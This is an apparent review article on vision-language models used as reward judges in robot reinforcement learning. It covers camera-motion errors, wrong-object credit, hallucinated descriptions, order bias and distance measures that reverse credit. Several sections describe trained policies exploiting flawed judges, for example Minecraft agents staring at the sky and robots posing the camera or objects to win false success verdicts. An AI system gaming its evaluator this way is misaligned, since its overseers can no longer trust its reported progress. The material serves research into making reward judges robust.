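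The models often missed small movements. In a separate test, Tan and colleagues sorted clips of an approaching camera by the strength of the movement and asked models whether the camera was approaching or still. With eight frames per clip, Gemini 3 Pro recognised 85 percent of the strong approaches but only 29 percent of the weak ones. With 32 frames, it still recognised only 29 percent of the weak ones. This matters for judges that reward every step because a robot's camera may move only slightly between steps. If the judge treats the camera as still, it may attribute the change in the picture to the objects.

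Models also confused the movement of objects with that of the camera. In one clip, the camera moves backward in front of racing cars that are catching up with it. The cars grow in the picture, and models answered that the camera was moving forward. Tan and colleagues give this as an example but don't measure how often it happens. The reverse mistake, taking the camera's movement for an object's, would do more harm in a change judge, because the judge would credit the robot with moving things it never touched. Questions about the camera alone can't measure how often models make that mistake.

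The most recent results are better. Cheng and colleagues tested models on three existing collections of questions about camera movement, some with yes-or-no answers and some with four choices. GPT-6 Astra averaged 82 percent, about the same as the 48 people who took part, who averaged 80. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 63 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 56. The differences were also large for the movements that matter most here:

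| Camera movement | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 4.8 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward or backward | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Sideways | 80% | 56% | 80% |
| Turning left or right | 86% | 51% | 70% |
| Zoom | 83% | 56% | 82% |

At least one general-purpose model can therefore name camera movements about as well as people can, so the poor scores of older models no longer apply to the whole class. But a team building a judge can't assume that every recent VLM can do this.

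Smaller models can learn it too. Cheng and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters to answer questions while also predicting the camera's path and the movement of points across the picture, and it averaged 83 percent. In shorter training runs, the full method reached 69 percent. Without the two prediction tasks, it reached 55.5 percent, barely above the starting model's 55.2 percent, so training on more questions and answers about camera movement was apparently not enough by itself.

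How far these scores carry over to change judges is uncertain. A judge that compares two pictures has much less information than a model that watches a clip. When Cheng and colleagues cut their model's maximum input from 128 frames to 32, its score on one collection fell by 7 points, and two frames would probably lower it further. A model may also identify the camera movement correctly when asked about it, yet fail to allow for it when asked about progress.

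### Agents that learned where to look

Minecraft provided early cases of agents that earned reward through their choice of view. Players see the world through their character's eyes and can turn the view freely. Several research groups trained agents with MineCLIP, a model that learned from YouTube videos of the game and their transcripts. MineCLIP compares the agent's latest 16 frames with a sentence such as "hunt a cow in plains with a diamond sword" and gives a higher reward for a closer match. It is a state judge because it scores one clip against a text.

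In *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) used this reward to train agents to hunt chickens. After a million steps in each of four training runs, the success rate was zero. The agents tended to keep looking at the sky, so Jiang and colleagues infer that the sky earned a high reward. They attribute this to the reward model's training data, in which videos and transcripts often didn't match. The success rate rose to 15 percent with the same kind of model trained on cleaner data, which fits their explanation.

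None of the geometric effects explains this failure, because the sky doesn't look like a nearby chicken. But the failure does show how easily an agent that controls the view can exploit a judge's errors. A robot has to move objects into a misjudged arrangement before it can exploit the error, but an agent can exploit a misjudged view by turning its head.

*Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Lu, 2024) reports that agents trained with MineCLIP tended to stare at an animal from a distance. The reward didn't rise consistently as an agent approached, so once the animal was in view, the agent had little to gain from walking up to it.

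The replacement is also a state judge, and it deliberately rewards two of the cues that camera movement alone can produce. It estimates which parts of the current frame show the target and gives more reward when the target is larger and closer to the middle. Both cues suit hunting, because the agent has to reach the animal and aim at it. The success rate rose from 4 to 71 percent for cows and from 0 to 30 percent for chickens.

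In a version of the task with two cows, removing the extra weight for the middle of the frame lowered the success rate from 67 to 15 percent. Jiang and Lu suggest that an agent could then collect reward by keeping both cows in view instead of approaching one. If so, rewarding size alone again let agents earn reward by choosing a view instead of doing the task. The full reward also helped agents dig holes and lay carpets, where the goal is not to approach a target, so a cue that agents can fake by moving the camera may still guide learning in the right direction.

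### Wrist cameras and recent judges

More recently, *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained robot-arm policies from scratch with VLMs as the only source of reward. GPT-5 and Gemini received the task, the previous and current pictures, and their own previous estimate of progress, and then estimated current progress as a percentage. This makes them similar to judges of visual change, but the reward came from the percentage itself rather than from its change, so a policy could keep collecting reward by staying in a state that the judge overrated.

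Schroeder and colleagues varied which pictures the two models received on ten simple simulated tasks. Policies succeeded most often when the judge received only the external camera's previous and current pictures. They succeeded less often when it received the wrist camera's pictures, alone or with the external ones, or when it also received pictures from the start of the attempt. On the real robots, both models also struggled with wrist views and with images that combined the two cameras. They sometimes reported several robots because the combined image showed the same one twice.

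This supports using an external camera with general-purpose VLMs of that generation. It is weaker evidence about camera movement, because a wrist camera differs from an external one in other ways. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the gripper often blocks or fills the wrist camera's view, which could explain the result even if the judges had corrected perfectly for the camera's movement.

A judge trained for the purpose can apparently cope with wrist views. Schroeder and colleagues' model, SOLE-R1, received the wrist and external views combined in one image. Policies trained on its rewards reached at least 50 percent success on 24 of 40 tasks. Policies trained with GPT-5 and Gemini as judges, which saw only the external view, reached that level on 7 and 5 tasks respectively. But SOLE-R1 had also learned from more than a million examples of reasoning about robot videos, many of which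 showed failed attempts, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the second view contributed.

In their analysis of failed runs, Schroeder and colleagues write that policies learned to place "the camera or objects" so that general-purpose VLMs confidently reported success. This comes closest to the exploitation we would expect from the geometry, but they don't separate the camera cases from the object cases. In their main experiments, GPT-5 and Gemini saw only the external view, which a robot arm doesn't normally move, so most of the exploitation there probably involved the arm and the objects.

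A controlled test would train the same policy with the same change judge twice, once with a camera the policy can move and once with a fixed one. It would then count how often the judge approved steps in which only the camera had moved. Neither the Minecraft studies nor Schroeder and colleagues ran this test. The geometry and these related cases make it plausible that a policy would learn to exploit a change judge by moving its camera, but these studies did not measure whether it does.

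## Why do wrong objects and look-alike arrangements pass as progress?

A fixed camera with a clear view removes many of the problems described so far, but a judge can still approve a step that achieves nothing. If the instruction is to put the red cup on the shelf and the robot picks up the blue one, a judge may reward the step even though the pictures clearly show the mistake.

The remedy depends on whether the pictures lack the information needed to decide or the judge fails to use it. One way to tell is to ask whether a careful person with the same pictures and instruction could have avoided the error. Here they could, so a second camera would only show the blue cup again. The judge needs to check what it sees against the instruction.

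### Four kinds of look-alike

An object resting on a surface can look the same to a camera as one held just above it. Suppose a robot has to put a toy on a towel, and a camera looks straight down from one metre above the towel. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a toy 8 centimetres wide covers 40.0 pixels when it lies on the towel and 40.4 pixels when the gripper holds it a centimetre higher. Shadows aside, a judge can't tell the two apart. A camera at table height, also one metre away, would show a gap of 5 pixels, so adding that view would let the judge see whether the toy is on the towel.

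Cameras don't record how firmly the gripper holds the toy, though. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the state judge Robometer, lists contact forces and grasp stability among the things the judge may miss until they have visible effects. To assess the grip, a judge would have to wait until the robot lifts the toy or get a signal from a touch sensor.

A robot can also make the right motion without producing the intended effect, for example by pressing a switch that doesn't flip. A judge can usually detect this, but only by looking at the switch or the lamp instead of the arm. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, recorded a robot trying to hit the Enter key on a keyboard. The only proof of success was a small change on the computer's screen, which the final frame didn't show. In one failed attempt, the gripper came close to the key without pressing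 it. Robometer gave this attempt nearly the same score as a successful one. RoboReward, a state judge that grades whole executions from 1 to 5, scored it as a success. Both judges received frames from the whole video. A change judge that compared only the first and last frames would not have had the information needed to tell success from failure.

People can usually spot the right action performed on the wrong object. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot was supposed to put an onion in a big pot, but left it on the table and put an egg in the pot instead. The reach, grasp and release can look the same for both objects. The paper's comparison models often relied on such coarse cues about objects and actions, both when scoring one video and when comparing two.

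Finally, the robot can put the right object in the wrong place or do the right steps in the wrong order. Liang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward models that the grasp, the transport and the release can all succeed even then. The final picture usually shows when an object is in the wrong place, but it may not show that the steps were done in the wrong order. Suppose the robot has to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. If it puts the lid on first, the covered pot looks the same as it would with the corn inside. Corn lying on the table would reveal the mistake, but if the corn is out of view, another camera beside the pot can't see through the lid. An earlier picture could show whether the corn went in, but a judge that compares only neighbouring moments doesn't have one.

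### How a comparison hides the mistake

Comparing two pictures cancels out what they share, such as lighting and clutter. If both were taken after the robot picked up the blue cup, which is the wrong one, the comparison cancels out that mistake too.

Suppose a robot is told to put a cup on a shelf but picks up one of the wrong colour, and a judge compares pictures taken before and after each step. In the first pair, the gripper starts empty beside two cups and ends up holding one. In the second pair the cup moves closer to the shelf, and in the third it arrives there. Each pair shows the kind of change that the instruction leads a judge to expect. The cup's colour makes all three steps wrong, but it is the same in both pictures of every pair, so a judge can describe each change correctly and approve it without checking which cup the instruction named.

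To decide whether the red cup is on the shelf, a judge has to look for a red cup. The question "is the second image closer to completing the task?" also refers to the instruction, but a judge can often answer it from the movement alone. Only a small share of VLAC's training examples had the wrong task description, so it was trained little on checking the images against the instruction. Robo-Dopamine has an advantage because it also receives a picture of the goal, which would show the red cup on the shelf, but it can still go wrong if it compares only the general arrangement.

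Tests by Liang and colleagues, which included change judges, support this explanation. General-purpose VLMs were much better at detecting lost progress when the robot dropped something than when it put something in the wrong place. A drop looks like a setback under any instruction, but a wrong placement looks like progress until the judge checks the destination.

Memmel and colleagues give an extreme example of a judge that measures change without checking the task. They asked GPT-5.3 to assign rewards throughout a video for the task "unfolding the shirt", although the robot in the video was folding it. The model wrote a short program that measured how much each frame differed from the one before and scaled the results between 0 and 1. This program would reward any movement, whether the robot folded the shirt, unfolded it or only waved its arm. This is a single example, and most judges are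 more sophisticated.

### What a model described after scoring wrongly

When a judge misses visible evidence, it may have overlooked it or described something that never happened. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) looked for invented events in descriptions by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained to reason about robots. The model acted as a state judge, watching a whole attempt and scoring the result from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues picked three attempts it had scored wrongly and asked it to "Describe the video in great detail."

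| What the robot did | Score | How the model described the decisive moment |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the handle, so the drawer stayed closed | 5 | The fingers close around the handle and the arm pulls back |
| Pulled the drawer open | 2 | The gripper is in front of the handle, ready to grasp it |
| Held a toy monkey above a towel | 5 | The gripper lowers the toy and places it on the towel |

The model described the scenes well, down to the label on a can of green beans, but made errors about the moments that decided the outcome. In the two failed attempts, it added a grasp and a placement that the videos didn't clearly show, and in the successful one, it left out the opening of the drawer. Lee and colleagues suggest that in the first case the model filled in what typically happens when a gripper approaches a handle.

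Its description of that attempt doesn't justify the score. According to the description, the arm dragged the whole wooden box by the handle. Taken literally, this would have moved the box without opening the drawer.

The closed drawer is a clear case of unused information, because the video showed that it hadn't opened. The toy is harder to classify, because Lee and colleagues call it "obviously hovering" in one passage but describe the final frame as ambiguous in another. If the frame was ambiguous, a side view might have helped.

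The descriptions are only indirect evidence of how the model scored progress, since it wrote them in response to a separate prompt. Three hand-picked examples also can't show how often these errors happen, and Google has since released Gemini Robotics ER 2. But the older model's scores were poor enough to limit training. When Lee and colleagues used them as the reward on a real robot, success rose from 5 to 10 percent for the toy and from 10 to 45 percent for the drawer. With rewards from a person, it reached 75 and 90 percent. Each figure comes from 20 trials, and the gap may be partly due to successes the model missed, as well as progress it credited wrongly.

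### Full marks for the wrong object

Lee and colleagues built their own judge, RoboReward, partly to make scores depend more closely on the instruction. Most available robot recordings show successes, so they created failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot could earn partial credit if the instruction was to put the pepper on the shelf, and no credit if it was to clean the pot. They also created failures by cutting successful videos short. The guidelines for checking the labels listed handling the wrong object as an example of behavior that should get the lowest score.

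Training on these artificial failures reduced scoring errors. Without them, the smaller version of RoboReward was off by an average of 1.45 points on the five-point scale. The error was 1.08 with the changed instructions but not the shortened videos, and 0.85 with the full training.

RoboReward still gave the maximum score for the wrong object when Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used it to train a real robot. The task was to put a bowl on the table, and the robot started with a pretrained policy that succeeded 20 percent of the time. That policy's mistakes included collisions and moving the wrong object. One training run used RoboReward and another used Robometer. In both, the judge supplied the reward and determined when an attempt had succeeded.

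Success rose to 55 percent with RoboReward and to 85 percent with Robometer after about 45 minutes. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues attribute the gap to RoboReward's tendency to give the maximum score for unrelated actions, such as picking up the wrong object. These scores encouraged the robot to repeat the mistake and, because they counted as success, ended the attempt before the robot could correct it.

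The mechanism is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. The paper doesn't report how many wrong-object attempts earned the maximum score. The judges also differ in other ways, since RoboReward gives one of five scores while Robometer estimates progress on a continuous scale. Each policy had 20 test trials, with 11 successes against 17, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Overall, success still rose by 35 percentage points with RoboReward.

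In a second experiment, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on, and the judge decided when to move on to the lid. Success rose from 20 to 70 percent with Robometer but stayed at 20 percent with RoboReward. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues blame the lack of improvement on inaccurate rewards and unreliable transitions between the two stages. If the judge wrongly decided that the corn was in the pot, the robot would move on to the lid too early and do the steps out of order.

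Both judges in these experiments are state judges. A change judge that approved the wrong object could do the same harm if it also decided when the task was finished, as Robo-Dopamine does. Even if it didn't decide that, it could reward the robot at every step toward the wrong result.

Robometer also makes this mistake, even though its training included videos paired with the instruction for a different task. It learned to assign zero progress to these videos, but a video of an entirely different task is easier to reject than one in which the robot performs the right action on a neighbouring object. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later found that Robometer barely distinguished opening the wrong drawer from opening the right one.

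### Describing first and checking afterwards

If a judge has the information but doesn't use it, asking it differently may help. Memmel and colleagues believe that a model told the task tends to describe whatever happens as if the robot were accomplishing it. Their method, D&A, therefore separates describing from judging. A VLM first lists the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones, then describes the video using this list but without seeing the instruction. In a separate call, the model receives the instruction and the written description, states what the finished scene should look like, and scores each moment against that. The prompt forbids renaming an object to fit the task or accepting a substitute that could serve the same purpose.

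In one test, a real robot had to put the fruit in a bowl, but its policy kept picking up an ice cream cone instead of the banana and succeeded 10 percent of the time. D&A gave no reward for the cone, and after about 90 minutes of training with it, the robot succeeded every time. The other judge, TOPReward, uses the probability a VLM assigns to "True" when asked whether the video matches the instruction. It gave high rewards for both objects, and the robot trained with it ended at 5 percent success. But D&A used Gemini 3 Flash while TOPReward used a smaller open model, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

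A comparison using the same model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, is more informative. Memmel and colleagues measured how well its final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The result was 0.49 when the model received the video and the task together and 0.63 with the full method. Because the model and videos were the same, the model had not been using all the information available to it in the first case. Having it state what success would look like, without hiding the task, raised the result to 0.56.

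Hiding the task without providing the list of objects lowered the score to 0.34, because the descriptions left out important objects or didn't identify them clearly. Although the instruction can bias a judge, it also helps the judge focus on the relevant objects.

The descriptions from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 suggest a limit to this remedy. The prompt didn't mention the task, yet the model still described a grasp and a placement that hadn't happened. Expectations about what robots usually do can apparently cause such errors even when the model isn't given the instruction, and checking the written description afterwards can't reveal them. Memmel and colleagues also warn that exact distances and spatial relations are hard to put into words. The method should therefore help more with a wrong object, such as an ice cream cone in place of a banana, than with a small gap, such as a toy a centimetre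 above a towel.

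## How can a judge reward movement away from the goal?

A judge trained on successful recordings may treat whatever comes later in them as better. If a robot picks up the right cup but drops it on the way to the shelf, and the arm carries on without it, the judge may still reward the movement, because the arm reaches the shelf near the end of those recordings.

Even a judge that measures the distance between cup and shelf perfectly might reward the wrong step, because some routes to the goal first lead away from it.

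### Learning progress from the clock

Recordings of successful work come with free labels, because the later of two frames is usually nearer completion. Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, turned this into a reward. Their program draws two frames from the same demonstration video and trains a network to give the later one a higher score u(s). It uses the same Bradley–Terry model as RL-VLM-F, but the order of the frames replaces the VLM's preference. If the starting frame has a score of 0, the probability that another frame is further along is

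p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u(s))).

The reward for each step is log p(s), which is always negative and rises toward zero as the frames look like they come from later in time. The trained network is a state judge because it scores one frame at a time, although it learned from comparisons across time.

The method assumes that the demonstrations are optimal and move steadily toward the goal. Even if this is true, the network learns only about the states they contain. According to Yang and colleagues, a policy trained on log p(s) alone exploits the reward in other states, where the network may give scores far too high. In their example of a small maze with two walls, a network trained on 20 demonstrations gave high scores to regions the expert had never visited, and always moving toward a higher score did not necessarily lead to the goal.

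Their remedy is to keep the policy close to the demonstrations. A classifier estimates the probability D(s) that a frame comes from a demonstration and not from the robot's own attempts (this D is unrelated to the remaining distance). The reward becomes

log p(s) + α [log D(s) − log(1 − D(s))],

where α sets the strength of the constraint. With α = 1, consider a frame that looks nearly finished, with p = 0.95, but has only a 10 percent chance of coming from a demonstration according to the classifier. It earns −0.05 − 2.20 = −2.25. A frame that looks no further along than the start, with p = 0.5, earns −0.69 if the classifier can't tell it from a demonstration. The policy therefore gains more from the ordinary frame. The classifier also keeps training on the robot's latest attempts, so it can learn to recognise new exploits.

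With this reward, a real robot arm learned six tasks, including opening a drawer and sweeping objects off a table. A method that used only a classifier failed at three of the tasks and left 60 percent of the objects on the table when sweeping. The ranking was clearly useful, but we can't tell from this comparison how much exploitation the classifier prevented, because both methods used one.

The constraint also has a likely drawback. A flawless demonstration never shows a robot dropping a cup or reaching down to pick it up again, so the classifier would lower the reward for both. This would discourage the drop but give little help with recovering from it.

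Adding recordings of mistakes doesn't solve the problem if the frames are still labeled by elapsed time. Suppose a cup slips at frame 50 of a 100-frame recording and the robot picks it up again at frame 70. The labels rise from 0.50 to 0.70 while the robot isn't holding the cup. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Event2Reward* that models trained on time labels can therefore reward the actions that caused a loss.

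A common workaround is to play successful recordings backward and label the result as lost progress. But a reversed recording of a cup going onto a shelf shows a gripper carefully taking it down, not a cup falling. As Nie and colleagues point out, such edits can't add failure states that the original recordings lack. VLAC, a change judge that learned about backward change from reversed pairs, has the same limitation. Negative examples do help. *TimeRewarder* (2025) describes a change judge that learns the distance in time between two frames. When trained without negative examples, it rated failures as partial successes.

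### A preference for the second image

A change judge can also favour the later picture because it comes second in the prompt. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) reports a strong bias of this kind in a small open VLM. Its method learns a score from the VLM's comparisons, much as RL-VLM-F does.

To check the answers, they took 100 images per task from successful runs and showed the VLM every pair in both orders. Including each image paired with itself, this made 10,000 comparisons per task. A judge without a bias would choose the first and second image about equally often. The model Ovis2 nearly always chose the second in four tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm:

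| Task | Chose first image | Chose second image | No preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 1,906 | 8,094 | 0 | 59.4% |
| Open a window | 639 | 9,361 | 0 | 54.7% |
| Open a drawer | 567 | 9,335 | 98 | 47.7% |
| Open a door | 1,117 | 8,857 | 26 | 48.5% |

Accuracy here leaves out the answers without a preference. Always choosing the second image would have given 49.5 percent.

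These counts also limit how often the model can have been consistent. To prefer the same image in both orders, it has to choose the first image once. It did so only 639 times in the window task, so it was consistent on at most 639 of the 4,950 different pairs, or 13 percent. Given the overall accuracy, at least nine in ten of these consistent answers must have been right. By the same arithmetic, consistent answers for the drawer and the door were wrong more often than right. Asking in both orders and keeping only the consistent answers would therefore have improved the labels for the window but made them worse for the drawer.

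The bias was much weaker in a simulated kitchen, where Müller and Kudenko used another small model, Qwen3-VL, and a more detailed prompt. When the model stated a preference, it chose the second image 42 to 60 percent of the time, depending on the task, and its accuracy was 60 to 75 percent. Not every VLM therefore has a strong order bias, but anyone who uses one as a judge has to test for it.

In this study the bias did limited harm because the program drew the pairs at random, so a good image came first about as often as second. Contradictory labels for similar pairs pull the images' scores together, which weakens the reward without consistently favoring worse images. A change judge lacks this protection if its prompt always puts the earlier image first. With Ovis2's bias, it would approve most steps, including the one in which the robot drops the cup. Testing the judge on successful recordings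 in their normal order wouldn't reveal the problem, because the second image really is better there.

Müller and Kudenko also trained policies with these labels. They used the learned score as a potential and added the resulting reward to an accurate one from the simulator, which was 1 for every step the object spent in its goal position. On the drawer and door tasks, where the labels were no better than chance, the policies did slightly better than with the simulator's reward alone. When the learned score itself was the additional reward, as in RL-VLM-F, the policies did worse on these tasks than with the simulator's reward alone. Using the score this way also interfered with learning to press the button, turn on a burner and flip a light switch.

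Another test on the door task replaced the VLM with a program that gave correct labels with a fixed probability. Labels that were right 60 percent of the time were enough to speed up learning. Labels that were always wrong tended to slow learning at first, but the policies still learned the task. Rewarding only differences in a potential limits the damage from wrong scores, but the policies also needed the simulator's accurate success signal. Robo-Dopamine's real-robot setup has no such independent signal, because the same judge decides when the task is finished.

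### When the route begins by moving away

Accurate measurement doesn't help if the judge measures the wrong distance. Suppose a robot has driven up to a wall and the goal is 2 metres straight ahead, on the other side. The only opening is 3 metres to the left.

| | In front of the goal, at the wall | At the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance to the goal | 2.0 m | 3.6 m |
| Shortest route to the goal | 6.6 m | 3.6 m |

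Driving to the opening nearly halves the remaining route but increases the straight-line distance to the goal by 1.6 metres. A change judge that used the straight-line distance would penalize every step toward the opening and reward every step back. This is reversed credit, even though the judge made no perceptual error.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested how much harm such a measure can do. They evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze by repeatedly selecting the highest-scoring ones and varying them. A controller scored higher the closer the robot ended to the goal. In the harder of two mazes, dead ends led close to the goal, and the route to the goal passed through areas with much lower scores. Only 3 of 40 runs produced a controller that reached the goal, compared with 4 of 40 when the scores were random, so selecting by distance worked no better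 in this maze than selecting at random.

In the hard maze, a search that ignored the goal succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. It rewarded controllers for ending far from where earlier ones had ended, so a robot gained nothing by returning to a familiar dead end. Its advantage over rewarding closeness to the goal depended on the maze. In the easier maze, both methods always succeeded, though the search for new endpoints needed only a third as many trials. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, the search for new endpoints succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and the search by distance to the goal in 2 of 100. Robots could now keep finding new places to stop outside the maze without learning to get through it.

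Reinforcement learning can fail in the same way. In a maze used by Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, an agent rewarded for ending close to the goal learned to exploit a corridor at the top and never reached the goal in five training runs. Their remedy still uses distance but makes crowded dead ends less attractive. The program runs two attempts from the same starting point, and each attempt treats the other's endpoint as a place to avoid. An attempt that misses the goal receives

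min(0, −distance to the goal + distance to the other attempt's endpoint).

In the example with the wall, two attempts that both stop in front of the goal receive −2 each. If one of them stops at the opening instead, it receives −3.6 + 3 = −0.6. This is better than stopping in front of the goal, whereas the plain distance reward would have made it worse, at −3.6. The program usually leaves the attempt that ended closer to the goal out of training unless it succeeded, so the policy isn't drawn back to the dead end. With this change, the agent found the goal in all five runs.

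Both experiments scored the final position from exact coordinates, without cameras or a trained judge. That is closer to a state judge than to a change judge. But the problem is in the distance measure, so a change judge that rewards every reduction in that distance has it too.

### Letting go to grasp again

A robot arm may also need to take a detour, even with no walls in the way. Suppose it holds a tilted peg 1 centimetre above a hole. To straighten the peg, the arm has to set it down 10 centimetres away and pick it up again. This increases the distance between peg and hole tenfold but brings the task closer to completion. Pushing the tilted peg against the rim would reduce the distance without helping to get the peg into the hole.

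The shortest route around a wall can be measured on a map, but the effort left for the peg depends on what the robot can do with its current grip, which may be hard to see. The same visible change can also either increase or reduce the remaining distance D. If the gripper is holding the peg in the earlier picture and the peg lies on the table in the later one, the robot may have dropped it by accident, which increases D, or put it down on purpose, which reduces D. A person watching the whole recording can often tell which happened from what the robot does next, but a judge that rewards each step as it happens doesn't have those later frames.

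*Grana* (2026) gives an example of a longer recovery. A robot loses a screw that it should insert into a hole. It then picks up a drill, brings it to the empty hole, puts it back, and reaches for the screw again. The training target stays at 6/9 of the whole task during these 19 seconds, then rises, reaching 7/9 when the screw is in. If the drill normally comes after the screw, a judge that relies on time order could easily approve the drill's arrival at the hole, since the scene would look like a later stage.

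The target works well for the drill, but it gives no credit for the start of the robot's return to the screw. That movement is necessary, so it reduces D. So even a carefully made label can fail to credit part of a recovery.

### Training on setbacks and retries

Several recent judges have learned from recordings that contain real mistakes. The three described here are state judges, because they estimate task progress from the current images and some memory of earlier ones.

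Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, ask annotators to mark only the moment when a correction starts. Training treats this moment as a low point, so scores should fall in the period before it and rise in the period after it. This teaches the judge to credit the beginning of a retry even if the robot is backing away from the object. Outside these periods, the judge still learns from elapsed time.

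In test recordings of a real robot doing four tasks, the trained judge scored the state before the mistake higher than the state at the retry in 74 percent of cases. The general-purpose judge Robometer did so in 9 percent. Yet on flawless recordings, Robometer's scores had the highest correlation with time order, at 0.994, so this correlation is a poor predictor of whether a judge will give a lower score after a mistake.

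The comparison with Robometer gives the new judge an advantage, because it had learned from 30 annotated recordings of each task. Qin and colleagues also built a better baseline, a judge based on the same pretrained model but trained to predict the steps left until success, which reached 30 percent. Drawing dips into the progress labels by hand gave 49 percent. Marking which of two states was better therefore worked better than assigning a number to the lost progress.

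The judges' progress estimates were then used to weight human demonstrations, so that a policy would imitate segments more strongly when estimated progress rose. The average success rate was 41 percent when all segments counted equally, 63 percent with the baseline judge's weights, and 80 percent with the new judge's. These policies learned by copying fixed recordings, not by trying to raise the judge's score, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy would learn to exploit the judge.

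Labels for mistakes can also depend on elapsed time. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, collected 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles. In 263 of them, the robot made a mistake and recovered. Their target for progress rises steadily through each stage of the task but falls during a marked error, usually as fast as it had been rising. For example, if progress is at 40 percent and has been rising by 0.1 percentage points per frame, an error of 50 frames lowers it to 35 percent. It then rises evenly to its planned value at the end of the stage. The size of the fall depends mainly on how long the error lasts, not on how much work the robot has lost, so quickly dropping an object can lower the target less than a slow, failed grasp.

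Their judge, REMORA, keeps a running memory of what its cameras have shown. It estimates the probability of each level of progress and, when several levels are plausible, selects the one closest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, where 25 of 120 test recordings contained mistakes, REMORA's average error was 3.3 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for SARM, an earlier model trained on the same targets. SARM ordered the moments of a recording slightly better, with a correlation of 0.978 compared with REMORA's 0.959. REMORA's lead was larger on the parcel task, but only one of that task's 196 test recordings contained a mistake.

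Even the bottle results provide little evidence about setbacks, because marked errors make up only about 3 percent of the annotated frames in that task. A judge could miss many of them and still have a low average error. Wang, Niu and colleagues do show one recording in which REMORA follows a fall and recovery more closely than SARM. When they used the median of the estimated probabilities instead of selecting the level closest to the previous estimate, the average error on the bottle task rose to 6.0 points.

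These methods also differ on what counts as a setback and when credit should resume. Wang, Niu and colleagues lower the target for an empty grasp, but Nie and colleagues count a failed grasp as a setback only if the robot already had hold of the object. Qin and colleagues raise the score as soon as a correction starts, which suits the robot that has to put down its peg. But if the correction fails, this rule rewards a useless retreat, and they acknowledge that unsuccessful corrections may not fit their assumption. Nie and colleagues recognise a recovery only once the robot has regained what it lost. This avoids rewarding movement that recovers nothing, but it may leave the robot with little guidance while it recovers.

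The best evidence that such training helps reinforcement learning comes from Nie and colleagues. Their annotations, made by people and GPT-5.6 Sol, mark where a robot stalls, loses progress or recovers. If a cup falls and the robot picks it up again, the judge should score the fallen cup lower than the states before the fall and after the recovery. Nobody has to decide what percentage of the task the fall undid. Flawless recordings with time labels still provide the overall scale.

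The real-robot experiments used the judge's estimates as a potential, alongside a reward for completing the task. After 30 minutes of training, policies succeeded in 60 percent of attempts on three insertion tasks, compared with 38 percent when Robometer provided the estimates and 23 percent with the completion reward alone. On three easier tasks, the rates were 90, 82 and 67 percent, in the same order. The judges differ in more than how they treat setbacks, so these results don't isolate the effect of that difference.

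A controlled experiment on four simulated tasks comes closer to isolating the effect of comparisons around setbacks and stalls. All versions of the judge started from the same model trained on time labels. Further training on time labels alone gave policies an average success rate of 19.6 percent over the course of learning. Adding the comparisons raised the average to 36.7 percent. Adding the same extra recordings without the comparisons gave 19.1 percent, so the gain came from the comparisons, not the extra recordings.

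The improved judge still made many mistakes. On 46 simulated recordings in which the robot lost progress and never regained it, its scores agreed with 54 percent of the annotated comparisons, up from 42 percent with time labels alone. A version trained only on the comparisons reached 59 percent, but its scores typically varied by only 0.002 over a recording, which gives a policy almost no reward to learn from.

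## How often do current judges approve the wrong change?

Measuring wrong credit requires recordings in which robots sometimes move further from completing the task, with labels marking when this happens. Liang and colleagues built such a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, from 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies and making their own mistakes. The videos come from RoboChallenge, a platform for testing robots, and cover 52 tasks on five types of robot, with up to three cameras per attempt. Liang and colleagues tested 27 judges on these videos, including seven general-purpose VLMs and 19 models built to judge robots.

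Annotators split each task into units, such as putting one book on the shelf, and marked when the robot completed a unit, failed an attempt or undid its work. A program turned these marks into a score for the state of the task over time. Between frames one second apart, this score rose 15,679 times and fell 1,702 times. When the score falls, the remaining distance D has grown, so a judge that scores the change as progress gives reversed credit.

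The main test leaves out steps on which the score stayed the same, so it doesn't measure unmet credit, which is credit given when the robot moves but the task is no closer to completion. A side analysis suggests that judges give such credit. It included 922 steps on which the robot had completed another action without advancing the task. When comparing two images, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 called these steps progress 9 to 10 percentage points more often than steps on which the robot had completed nothing.

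Ordinary recordings contain few of the most deceptive cases, so Liang and colleagues collected them in four contrast suites. Each suite sets executions that deserve credit against similar-looking ones that don't:

- **Action–Effect:** the robot makes the right motion without the required effect, for example by wiping a table with an empty gripper.
- **Semantic/Ordered Constraint:** the robot uses the wrong object or destination, leaves something out, or does the steps in the wrong order.
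- **Persistence/Reversal:** the robot achieves part of the task and later undoes it.
- **Visibility:** the camera shows too little of the scene to judge the task. Most of these videos have a counterpart that shows the same execution from a better angle.

### Why always answering "rising" does well

Suppose a test contains 100 steps, 90 rises and 10 falls, and a judge answers as follows:

| | Judge says "rising" | Judge says "falling" |
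|---|---|---|
| 90 real rises | 83 | 7 |
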